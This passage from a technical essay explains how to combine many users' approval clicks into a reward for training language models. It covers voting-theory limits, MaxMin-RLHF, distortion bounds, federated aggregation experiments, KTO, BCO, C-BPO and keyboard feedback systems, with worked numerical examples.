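But the escape works only if users' thresholds for approval don't depend on the other answers. Suppose the probabilities in the example measure how much each user likes an answer, and each user approves of any answer they like more than the average of those on offer. With only A and C, three users approve of A and two of C. If we add two useless answers that everybody rates at zero, the averages fall, and the three users who like short answers approve of C as well. C now wins by five approvals to three, although nobody has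 changed their mind about A or C. People who judge a chatbot by what they have recently seen from it may behave this way.

Approval voting also loses information about unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers answer A to answer B but always approves of both, the two answers get equal shares of approval. Reward models that predict probabilities reduce this problem, because users are usually a little more likely to approve of an answer they like better.

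Rules that combine numerical scores also fall outside Arrow's original theorem. However, the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility still holds if each person's scores have an arbitrary zero point and scale. To avoid it, the operator has to assume something about how one user's scores compare with another's.

### Comparing one user's scores with another's

Suppose Ana likes output D at 5 and output E at 2, while Ben likes D at 0.5 and E at 2.5. At first both users have an approval threshold of zero and a noise scale of one. The table shows the totals for D and E under three rules, and what happens when one user's threshold or scale changes:

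| Case | Sum of rewards | Lowest reward | Mean probability of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | D (5.5 against 4.5) | E (0.5 against 2) | E (81% against 90%) |
| Ana's threshold rises by 4 | D (1.5 against 0.5) | D (0.5 against −2) | D (68% against 52%) |
| Ben's scores are five times as large | E (7.5 against 14.5) | D (2.5 against 2) | D (96% against 94%) |

A higher threshold lowers Ana's reward for D and E by the same amount. The sum therefore favours D by one point in both of the first two rows:

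$$\sum_u \big(r_u(x,y) - t_u\big) = \sum_u r_u(x,y) - \sum_u t_u$$

The last term is the same for every output, so it can't affect the ranking. A constant threshold affects the minimum, because it can change which user counts as worst off. It also affects the mean probability, because the sigmoid is steep near the threshold and flat far from it. Changing the scale can reverse the result under any of the three rules.

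An operator can't make these comparisons from clicks, because clicks determine only the fraction $(r_u - t_u)/s_u$. Ben's scores could be five times as large because he feels more strongly or because he clicks more consistently. The operator can standardise each user's scores, but that assumes everyone has equally strong preferences.

Using approval probabilities is a simpler convention, in which one person's yes counts as much as another's. This is defensible, like giving each voter one vote, but it doesn't measure how much people benefit. It also gives very strict users little influence over the mean, since their probabilities hardly vary across responses.

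The minimum gives strict users too much influence. If a sixth user joined the original five and approved of A, B and C with probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, that user would always be the worst off, so the minimum would now favour A. Choosing A over B would raise the sixth user's approval probability by one percentage point but lower that of the two detail users from 0.6 to 0.2. This influence also gives users a reason to exaggerate their dislikes.

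One remedy is to measure how far each output falls short of each user's favourite. The largest shortfall for any user is then 0.75 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.45 for C, so B wins again. The product has the separate advantage of requiring a common zero point but no common scale, because halving all of one user's probabilities halves every output's product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Can one reward serve divided users?

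Critics of standard RLHF argue that a single reward model can't serve people who disagree. Their argument has four premises:

1. Users want different outputs for the same prompt.
2. A single reward gives each output one number, whoever is asking.
3. Training makes outputs with high numbers more likely.
4. A reward fitted to pooled feedback lies closer to the taste of the people who supply more of it.

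It follows that smaller groups get a language model that serves them worse than one trained for them alone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this argument into a theorem about pairwise choices. Its core is a short calculation. Suppose a minority supplies 20% of the feedback and picks the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, while the majority has no preference. The pooled probability is

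$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

This is 32 percentage points from the minority's true figure but only eight from the majority's. In general, the distance for a group that supplies a share $\rho_u$ of the feedback is proportional to $1-\rho_u$. Chakraborty and colleagues extend this to the parameters $\phi$ of a reward model:

$$\lVert \phi_{\text{pooled}} - \phi_u \rVert \ge \frac{\varepsilon_u\,(1-\rho_u)}{4B}$$

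Here $\varepsilon_u$ measures how distinctive the group's choices are, and $B$ is the largest possible size of an output's feature vector. They then show that the finished language model must fall short of the group's ideal by at least an amount that contains the same factor, $\varepsilon_u(1-\rho_u)$. This minimum shortfall grows as the KL penalty weakens.

The theorem that Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result compares the shared model with one trained for a single group. When groups have different ideals, any shared model falls short of that standard for at least one of them. The theorem therefore can't show that a better aggregation rule would remove the problem, but it does show why pooling leaves small groups with more of the shortfall.

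Their example used film reviews to create a majority that wanted positive text and didn't care about length, and a minority that wanted concise text and didn't care about sentiment. A language model trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups, so this example is an argument against pooling rewards, not against sharing a language model.

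Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, which sorts people's choices into groups by alternating between estimating which group each choice came from and fitting a reward model to each group. Training then concentrates on the group that currently fares worst. They report that this outperformed existing methods with GPT-2 and with the larger language model Tulu2-7B.

The first half of the theorem also holds for yes-or-no feedback, with little change. A pooled classifier learns a weighted average of the groups' approval probabilities, so its error for each group is again proportional to $1-\rho_u$. The second half doesn't automatically hold. Suppose lenient users approve of answers A and B with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and strict users with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The pooled classifier predicts both groups' approval badly, but everyone still gets their favourite answer, A.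 A version of the theorem for yes-or-no feedback would have to separate differences in strictness from differences in taste.

### How much welfare pooled choices can lose

Even an operator who only wants to maximize average utility (how much users like an output) may pick the wrong output by pooling users' choices. Suppose three quarters of users like output X slightly more than Y (0.2 against 0), and the rest like Y much more than X (1 against 0). If users choose their preferred output with probability $\sigma(5 \times \text{difference in utility})$, the first group picks X 73% of the time and the second picks Y over 99% of the time. X wins 55% of all choices, even though its average utility is only 0.15 and Y's is 0.25.

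Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied the worst possible case of this loss. They define distortion as

$$\max\; \frac{\text{average utility of the best possible language model}}{\text{average utility of the trained language model}}$$

where the maximum covers all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number $\kappa$ (5 in the example) describes how consistently users choose the output they like better.

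They proved that some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa = 5$, this is 2.5, so in the worst case even the best method reaches only about 40% of the possible average utility. For large $\kappa$, standard RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at least about $\kappa$ and at most a multiple of $\kappa^2$. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ or be unbounded, depending on how developers sample the pairs. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

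Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does better. It trains a language model whose outputs win at least half of all comparisons against any rival model that stays equally close to the reference model. With or without the KL limit, its distortion is about $\kappa/2$ for large $\kappa$, which is the minimum possible. This worst-case guarantee doesn't make NLHF the best rule for every population. In the kettle example, A beats both rivals, so without a KL limit NLHF would always produce A, although C has a higher approval share.

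These bounds apply to methods that ignore who made each choice. Gölz and colleagues point out that enough repeated comparisons from one person would reveal that person's utilities, apart from a constant. An operator with accurate per-user reward models could then add up the utilities and reduce the distortion to 1. This is a strong theoretical argument for keeping the models separate, but it assumes that everyone has the same $\kappa$ and the same range of utilities, so it doesn't solve the problem of comparing utilities across users.

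Whether the result applies to yes-or-no feedback depends on what the operator wants to maximise. Gölz and colleagues cite an older observation that if people vote for an option with probability equal to their utility, the vote total is an unbiased estimate of total utility. If the operator wants as many approvals as possible, a user's utility is the probability that they say yes. The approval share then measures the goal exactly, and with enough representative feedback the distortion is 1.

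If the goal is to maximize how much people like the outputs on average, choosing by approval share can pick the wrong one. Suppose ten users approve of any output they like at 0.5 or more. All ten like the first output at 0.55, while nine like the second at 1 and the tenth likes it at 0.45. The first output has the higher approval share, 100% against 90%, but its average liking is 0.55, compared with 0.945 for the second. Gölz and colleagues did not calculate a worst-case bound for such labels. A high average also doesn't protect every group, an issue that *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines for preference-based training.

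### Compromises, mixtures and separate models

The simplest reply to the critics is that a shared language model isn't limited to A, B and C, and can often write something that both sides like. It could give Ana her two lines and put the details underneath for those who want them. If every user approved of this new answer with probability 0.8, it would win under the mean, the product and the minimum. It would still lose to A in a pairwise contest if all users always chose the answer they were more likely to approve of. The choice of rule therefore affects whether training finds such a compromise.

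For some prompts there is no good compromise, and the operator has to decide how much to favour the worse-off users. Park and colleagues proposed a family of rules in which a single number $\alpha$ sets this balance:

$$R_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_u}\right)$$

The result approaches the mean as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the minimum as $\alpha$ becomes large and negative, and the maximum as it becomes large and positive. With the probabilities from the kettle example, the rule still favours C at $\alpha = -1$ (0.62 against 0.60 for B), but B has a very small lead at $\alpha = -2$.

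A language model draws its outputs at random, so it can also alternate between answers. If it wrote A 42% of the time and C 58% of the time, each of the five users would approve about 64% of the time, compared with 60% if it always wrote B. The effect of using the minimum therefore depends on where the operator applies it. Rating each output by its lowest user score favours B, while maximising the lowest user average over many outputs, as MaxMin-RLHF is designed to do, favours the mixture.

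A proportional rule would instead give each group its favourite answer in proportion to its size, so the language model would write A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. The three users who like short answers would then approve 72% of the time and the other two 50%. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from several models in this way preserves variety, which may suit creative work. But someone like Ana would still get six paragraphs 40% of the time.

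The argument's first premise can also be challenged, because users' tastes conflict only if the language model can't tell who is asking. If Ana writes "in two lines, please", or the system adds a description of her to the prompt, the shared model can give her A and somebody else C. Developers could also train separate language models or use each person's reward model to choose among several drafts. Such personalisation works for private questions about kettles, but it doesn't help when many people must read the same text, as with a Community Note. Halpern and colleagues also warn that it may narrow the information people receive and reinforce their existing views.

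### Experiments with countries and demographic groups

Theory shows that the rules can give different results, but not how much they differ in practice. In December 2025, Srewa and colleagues compared several rules in federated training. They used Pew Research Center survey data covering 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, and treated each country as one client. The shared language model, Gemma-2-2B, had to predict either the share of people who chose each answer or how the answers ranked by popularity.

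Each country's reward measured how closely the language model's output matched the prediction for that country from PluralLLM, the jointly trained preference predictor that *APPA* also uses. The server combined these rewards by taking their mean, minimum or maximum, or by using an adaptive rule.

The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries with low rewards in the past. If $h_g$ is the past reward of group $g$, its weight is

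$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

The server combines the rewards of the $N$ groups as $\log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$, where $r_g$ is a group's reward and $\alpha_g$ is its weight. In practice, this is close to a weighted average. A group whose past reward is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the other group's weight. When the groups' rewards are already similar, the server switches to the plain mean.

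Srewa and colleagues measured similarity with a fairness index. For each question it equals $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. The index is 1 when all groups get the same reward, even if that reward is low. It is also not very sensitive to differences between groups, since rewards of 0.7 and 0.9 for two groups still give 0.98.

The table shows results for ordering the answers when the reward gave more credit for placing the most popular ones correctly. This score is also named after Borda, but it measures agreement between two rankings and isn't a voting rule.

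| Rule | Average over countries | Worst country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The adaptive rule had the best average and the best fairness index. But of the four rules, the plain mean gave the highest score for the worst-scoring country, and the minimum, which is meant to protect that country, gave the lowest. The paper says the adaptive rule had the best result for the worst-scoring country, but the figures it quotes for this are the averages.

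Predicting answer shares was a weaker test of the rules. The fairness index was already 0.97 or 0.98 before reinforcement learning on two of the three measures of closeness. The adaptive rule switched to the plain mean when the index was above 0.9, so with those two measures as rewards it was probably identical to the mean for most of the training. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

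*APPA*, from April 2026, tested a revised version of the adaptive rule more widely. It smooths each group's past rewards over time and switches to the plain mean only when the fairness index reaches 0.99. The same researchers trained three language models with between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. Besides the international survey, they used OpinionQA, an American survey in which the clients are demographic groups defined by characteristics such as religion, income and party. The next table gives the scores for ordering answers, with the average over groups first and the worst group second:

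| Survey and language model | Mean | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
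| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

APPA clearly did best on the international survey. Its main result is an improvement of up to 28% over the plain mean for the worst group, which matches the first row, where the score rose from 0.359 to 0.461. On the American survey the rules' scores were closer, and the minimum gave the worst group a slightly better score with two of the three language models.

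APPA usually led by two or three hundredths in predicting answer shares. With Gemma-2-2B on the international survey, for example, the worst country scored 0.843 under APPA, 0.812 under the mean and 0.808 under the minimum. The one clear exception was the smallest language model on the American survey, where the average score was 0.823 under the minimum and 0.780 under APPA.

The two studies disagree about the plain mean. In December it gave the lowest-scoring country 0.47, the highest of any rule, but in April it gave 0.359, the lowest. Although both studies used the same survey, base model and kind of score, the training settings had changed, and the April reward also included credit for correctly formatted answers. The scores have no error ranges, so it's hard to tell how much of APPA's advantage comes from the rule. The researchers also judged success against PluralLLM's predictions,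 which may differ from what people in those countries would answer.

Neither experiment combined the rewards of individuals. A country's target is a set of percentages that already pools its people's opinions. If 60% of Nigerians give one answer and 40% another, the ideal output for Nigeria matches that split. But a chatbot's answer about limescale can't be 60% short and 40% long, so the aggregation rule has more conflict to resolve when it combines the rewards of individual users.

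Applying the minimum to individuals would also greatly increase the effect of errors in their reward models. Suppose 1,000 users would each approve an output with probability 0.6, and each reward model's estimate has a typical random error of 0.1. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates would be around 0.28. Training on the minimum would then mostly fit these errors, and the model giving the lowest score would vary from one output to another. Averaging the scores of similar users before taking the minimum would reduce this error, but users with rare tastes would again have to share a score with people unlike them.

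## Training a next-word predictor on the combined reward

Ana's thumbs-down applies to six paragraphs at once, and the combined reward also gives one score to each finished answer. The language model generates an answer one token at a time, perhaps 600 in all, so training has to turn that score into many changes in next-token probabilities. The first step is to work out how probable each whole answer should become.

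### The target with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Training on the combined reward has the same objective as training on a single reward model. For one prompt, the task is to find the probabilities $\pi(y)$, adding up to one, that maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, solve this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, an extra unknown that makes the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

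$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + R(y)/\beta$ minus a constant that is the same for every output. This gives the formula stated in the first section, now for the combined reward:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all outputs.

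In the kettle example, the mean probability of approval was 0.62 for the two-line answer A, 0.60 for the one-paragraph answer B and 0.65 for the six-paragraph answer C. Suppose the reference model finds the three equally likely. The table shows how often the trained model would write each answer, and how often the users would then approve:

| Model | A | B | C | All users approve | Three who like short answers | Two who want detail |
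|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 62% | 65% | 58% |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 64% | 54% | 80% |

C leads A in the combined reward by only three percentage points for both trained models. With the stronger penalty, the model still writes all three answers often. With the weaker one, it writes C more than three quarters of the time. That raises overall approval by just two points, but it lowers approval in Ana's group by 11 points and raises it in the other group by 22. The penalty therefore determines how much a narrow lead in the combined reward reduces the share of other outputs, and an operator who cares about fairness has to choose $\beta$ along with the aggregation rule.

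The trained model's output also depends on the reference model. If the reference model wrote C 1% of the time and split the rest between A and B, the trained model with $\beta = 0.02$ would write C only 6% of the time, even though C has the highest reward.

Each user's influence shrinks as the number of users grows. When $N$ users count equally, user $u$'s reward multiplies an output's weight by $e^{r_u/(N\beta)}$. Suppose one user's predicted approval of an output rises from 0.2 to 0.9, with $\beta = 0.02$. This makes the output about 1,100 times as likely relative to other outputs if there are five users, but only 1.04 times as likely if there are a thousand.

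### From whole answers to single tokens

In principle, the target for whole answers determines the probability of every token. Let $h$ be the text so far and $v$ a possible next token. Then

$$\pi(v \mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid h)\,\frac{V(hv)}{V(h)}$$

where $V(h)$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over all the ways the reference model might finish the text $h$. A token becomes more likely if it tends to lead to highly rewarded outputs.

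Suppose answer A begins with "Boil", while B and C both begin with "Limescale". The reference model starts with "Limescale" 67% of the time and then continues with B or C equally often. With $\beta = 0.02$, the trained model should start with "Limescale" 83% of the time and then continue with C 92% of the time. Multiplying these gives C an overall probability of 0.77.

Nobody can calculate $V$ exactly for a real language model, because there are far too many ways to finish a text. The usual method, a policy gradient, avoids this by learning from samples. The model writes an answer $y$, the combined reward scores it, and training changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

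$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The operator first subtracts the penalty, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, from $R$.

If C scores 0.65 and the baseline is 0.62, every token in its six paragraphs gets the same push of +0.03, including each "the". This works because tokens that are equally common in good and bad answers get pushes in both directions, which eventually cancel out. But this takes many samples, especially when answers are long and their rewards differ by only a few hundredths.

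Token-level credit can reduce this noise. A second model reads an unfinished answer and predicts its final reward, and each token's credit is the change in that prediction. Suppose that after the first two lines the model predicts a 60% chance that Ana will approve, and that this falls to 25% once a third paragraph begins. The tokens that start the third paragraph then get most of the negative credit. The credits for the whole answer add up to its actual reward minus the first prediction.

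To train such a predictor, Yang and colleagues copy the final click label to every step of the output. Ana's "no" would count against the opening words as well as the later paragraphs. If the same opening also begins answers she approves of, the predictor averages the labels and learns how often that opening leads to a "yes". This frequency depends on how the current language model tends to continue the opening, so the predictor needs new data as the model changes.

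Combining several users' predictions for unfinished text is simple if the operator uses the mean, because the average of the users' expected scores equals the expected average score. Other rules, such as taking the minimum, are harder. For example, if an opening leads to A or C equally often, users who like short answers have an expected approval of 0.675 and the others 0.575, so the minimum is 0.575. But the lowest approval is 0.20 for A and 0.45 for C, which average only 0.325. An operator who wants to protect the worst-off user of each finished answer has to predict 0.325, and can't get it by combining the users' separate expectations.

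### Steering the model without retraining it

An operator can also use the combined reward while the language model is writing, without changing the model's parameters. In reranking, the model writes several complete answers and the operator shows the one with the highest combined reward. *Supernotes* selected notes this way. Reranking is easy to set up, and the operator can change the aggregation rule at any time, but can only choose from answers the model has written. If the reference model writes C 1% of the time, C has a 10% chance of appearing among ten drafts and a 63% chance among a hundred. The operator can also use the selected answers as training data, as in FedBis, which ran DPO on its selector's choices.

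Reward-guided decoding uses the reward at every token instead. Yang and colleagues built such a system for Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, to recommend live streams. It isn't a text model, but it works like one. Each item has an identifier made of several codes, and a generator predicts the codes one after another. At each step, a small reward model estimates the probability $\hat r$ that the user will click if the identifier continues with a given code. The system then ranks the codes by

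$$\log P(\text{code}) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\hat r}{1-\hat r}$$

where $P$ is the generator's own probability. Suppose one code has a generator probability of 0.5 and a click probability of 0.3, while another has 0.2 and 0.7. The generator alone would choose the first. With $\beta = 1$, the second scores more than twice as much before taking logarithms (0.47 against 0.21).

The timing matters because the generator keeps only a limited number of unfinished identifiers at each step, and reranking can't recover a good item if the generator has already dropped its first code. On Kuaishou's data, guidance towards clicks raised the estimated click rate of the selected items by 3.2%. Retraining the generator raised it by 1.0% with DPO and by 2.0% with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. All three methods slightly reduced how often the generator found the items that users had chosen. Guidance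 towards virtual gifts raised the estimated gift rate by 5.7% but lowered the click rate by 0.6%. In a two-week test with real users, guidance towards clicks raised the click rate by 0.39% and viewing time by 0.69%.

These gains came from one reward model for all users and from very short sequences. A chatbot with separate reward models would need much more computation. If 1,000 users' models each scored 20 possible tokens at each of 600 steps, one answer would need 12 million evaluations. Reranking ten finished answers would need 10,000. Guidance at every token is therefore practical only if the operator first trains one model to predict the combined reward. Even then, choosing the best token at each step might not produce the best whole answer, because the correct score for a token depends on every way the text might continue.

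### Training on yes and no without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on clicks. Like DPO, they use an implicit reward, $r_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. Unlike DPO, they compare each output with a reference point instead of a second output. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, set out the losses of the two main methods, KTO and binary classifier optimisation (BCO):

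| Method | Loss after a yes | Loss after a no | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | $\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(r_\theta - z)]$ | $\lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(z - r_\theta)]$ | $z$: average implicit reward of other outputs in the training batch, or zero if that is negative |
| BCO | $-\log\sigma(r_\theta - \delta)$ | $-\log\sigma(\delta - r_\theta)$ | $\delta$: midpoint between the average implicit rewards of approved and rejected outputs |

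The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each yes and each no counts. If approved outputs have an average implicit reward of 0.6 and rejected ones −0.2, BCO's reference point is 0.2. Training then pushes the rewards of approved outputs above 0.2 and those of rejected outputs below it.

Minimizing BCO's loss also lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss, without needing two outputs for the same prompt. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$, $\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)$ is smaller than $\sigma(a+b)$. Because the reference point cancels, BCO's losses for an approved and a rejected output therefore always add up to more than DPO's loss for the same pair.

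The reference point appears in these formulas where the approval threshold $t_u$ appears in the model of Ana's clicks. But a pooled training run uses one reference point for all clicks, even though each user has their own threshold, so a strict user's "no" has the same effect as a lenient user's "no".

Pooled training also contains an aggregation rule. Suppose a share $q$ of the clicks on an output are positive. BCO's average loss is lowest when

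$$r_\theta - \delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

so the implicit reward follows the log-odds of the approval share. If $\delta$ could settle at the right level for the kettle question, BCO with $\beta = 0.1$ would write A, B and C with probabilities 0.20, 0.08 and 0.72. Using the approval share itself as the reward gave 0.32, 0.26 and 0.43 with the same $\beta$. The difference arises because log-odds change about four times as fast as probabilities near one half.

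KTO follows another rule. With equal weights of one, its average loss is

$$q + (1-2q)\,\sigma(r_\theta - z)$$

This is linear in $\sigma$, so whenever more than half of the clicks are positive, the loss keeps falling as the implicit reward rises. KTO would push A, B and C all up, with the strongest push on C. The probabilities can't all rise, so the outcome depends on how long training runs and on what the model would otherwise write.

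BCO also responds much more strongly than KTO to surprising clicks. If a user approves of an output whose implicit reward is four points below the reference point, BCO pushes that reward up about 55 times as hard as KTO does. KTO's weak response limits the damage from accidental clicks, but it would also reduce the influence of sincere clicks from someone with unusual tastes.

### Other people's texts as implicit noes

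Ma and colleagues' method, C-BPO, from May 2026, personalises a language model for people who have never given yes-or-no feedback. It treats a user's past texts as approved outputs and other people's texts as rejected ones. The problem is that most of what other people write isn't wrong for this user. Training the model to avoid other people's good headlines, for example, could make it worse at writing headlines.

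C-BPO corrects for this with a technique for data that contain positive and unlabelled examples. It assumes that a fraction $\alpha$ of other people's texts would suit the user and that the rest would not. Let $L^-_{\text{others}}$ and $L^-_{\text{own}}$ be the average losses from labelling other people's texts and the user's own texts "no". Subtracting the share that comes from suitable texts leaves an estimate for the unsuitable ones:

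$$L^-_{\text{unsuitable}} = \frac{L^-_{\text{others}} - \alpha\,L^-_{\text{own}}}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$ and losses of 0.9 and 1.2, the corrected loss is 0.7. If the corrected loss is negative, C-BPO replaces it with zero. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the usual loss from labelling the user's own texts "yes".

The method estimates $\alpha$ by training a classifier to tell the user's texts from other people's. If the classifier gives other people's texts an average probability of 0.2 of being the user's, and the user's held-back texts 0.8, then $\alpha$ is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. C-BPO also keeps separate running averages for the two kinds of text when it sets the reference point, so that a large supply of other people's texts can't lower the reference point.

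The experiments compared generated texts with what each user had really written. The table shows word overlap (ROUGE-1, from 0 to 1) for the language model Mistral-7B:

| Training | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General training on the task | 0.357 | 0.289 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.514 |
| User's own texts only | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
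| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| DPO, with generated texts as the losing outputs | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than training on the user's own texts alone, which supports the argument that using other people's noes without adjustment does harm. C-BPO had the best score in every column. Its advantage was largest when the other texts came from people who wrote very differently from the user.

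The results are weaker evidence about approval, because nobody judged the outputs and Ana may not want a chatbot to write the way she does. The users also had long histories, averaging about 260 to 1,300 texts per person depending on the task. In a test with less data, adding more of other people's texts made the results worse. C-BPO also needs direct access to those texts, so it can't be used where the data must stay on users' devices.

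C-BPO trains a separate add-on to the language model for each user. It couldn't train a shared language model in the same way, because each text would count as a yes for its writer and a no for everybody else. An operator could instead combine the finished personal models through their implicit rewards. With a weighted average, the target simplifies to

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_u \pi_u(y \mid x)^{w_u}$$

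where $\pi_u$ is user $u$'s personal language model, provided all of them use the same $\beta$ and reference model. But scoring one output would then require running a language model for every user. The implicit rewards also lack the information needed for some aggregation rules. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so its implicit reward can't be positive for every possible answer. It can show which kettle answer Ana likes best, but not whether she would approve of all three or none.

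Pooling everyone's clicks in KTO or BCO takes less compute, but it gives the operator no scores for individual users. Without those scores, the operator cannot measure how much users disagree or choose a rule for combining their scores.

### Keyboards, where the user types the right word

Phone keyboards use next-word predictors trained for many users, but they have little need for yes-or-no feedback. Agarwal, McMahan and Xu (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Federated Contextual Bandit Algorithms*, point out that when a keyboard suggests the wrong word, the user types the intended one. If the keyboard suggests "tea" and Ana types "coffee", her typing shows that she wanted "coffee", whereas a "no" would only rule out "tea" and leave thousands of other words. The keyboard can therefore train by ordinary next-word prediction, minimising $-\log \pi(\text{typed word} \mid \text{earlier words})$,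 without a reward model.

This works because the user is writing the text. A chatbot rarely gets such a label. Ana, for example, doesn't type the answer she wanted about limescale. The nearest equivalent is a draft that a user corrects before sending.

Keyboards also suggest emoji, stickers and searches. Users may not know the alternatives and can only react to what appears, so the keyboard gets no feedback on suggestions it never shows. Agarwal and colleagues used simulations of federated learning to test ways of varying the suggestions. Always showing the one with the highest predicted reward worked well if users' behaviour was stable and the model updated often. With slow updates or changing behaviour, some variety became important. One of the best methods, softmax, showed each suggestion with probability proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, which is the penalised target with equal reference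 probabilities. A low $\beta$ can therefore also limit feedback. With $\beta = 0.02$, the kettle model would show B only 6% of the time, so users would have few chances to correct the reward models' estimate of it.

#### Early systems that learned from reactions

*Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes how Google's keyboard, Gboard, learned from clicks on search suggestions. Someone who typed "Let's eat at Charlie's" might see a suggestion to search for the restaurant. Phones recorded whether users clicked on or ignored each suggestion, and Google used federated averaging to train one shared model to predict clicks. The model's inputs included the user's own past clicks, so it could make different predictions for different people. Gboard hid suggestions that scored below a threshold.

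The first version Google tested with users raised the click rate by 14.5% but kept only 77% of the clicks, because it also hid suggestions that users would have clicked. A stricter threshold raised the click rate by 34% but kept only 32% of the clicks. A system can therefore raise its approval rate by making fewer suggestions, even though fewer users get something useful. Later versions did better, and the third raised the click rate by 51% while keeping 82% of the clicks. The system was a filter rather than a next-word predictor trained on rewards, because the clicks never trained the model that generated the suggestions.

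Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *X2T*, used backspaces as noes in a typing system for people who can't use a keyboard. In the main experiment, 12 people looked at one of eight words on a screen, and a webcam estimated which word they wanted. If the user deleted the chosen word, the system recorded a no, and otherwise a yes. A reward model for that user learned to predict these reactions, and the system chose words by

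$$\pi(\text{word} \mid \text{image}) \propto P(\text{yes} \mid \text{image}, \text{word}) \times \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{word} \mid \text{image})$$

The reference model was the original gaze tracker. This is the same penalised target, with $R = \log P(\text{yes})$ and $\beta = 1$.

The method improved accuracy for 10 of the 12 people and needed less than 30 minutes of use. The task was unusually easy because there were only eight words, so a "no" ruled out a large part of the choice, and because users deleted wrong words and kept right ones 98.6% of the time. In another test, on recorded handwriting, models trained for four different people were 46% to 99.5% accurate for their own user but at most about 6% accurate for the others. Both tests trained per-user models on yes-or-no labels, although the labels in the handwriting test were simulated. But the people differed in how they wrote, not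 in what they liked, and Gao and colleagues had no reason to combine their models.

The Chinese company iFLYTEK came closer to training a text generator on the reactions of many users. In *Generative Input* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a language model with 2.6 billion parameters converts keystrokes into Chinese characters, suggests next sentences and rewrites messages. Volunteers picked their favourite from several candidates. The researchers then labelled the candidates in two ways:

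- Ranking labels scored a candidate by how often users picked it when the keyboard offered it.
- Yes-or-no labels marked a candidate positive if anyone had picked it in three months, and negative if nobody had.
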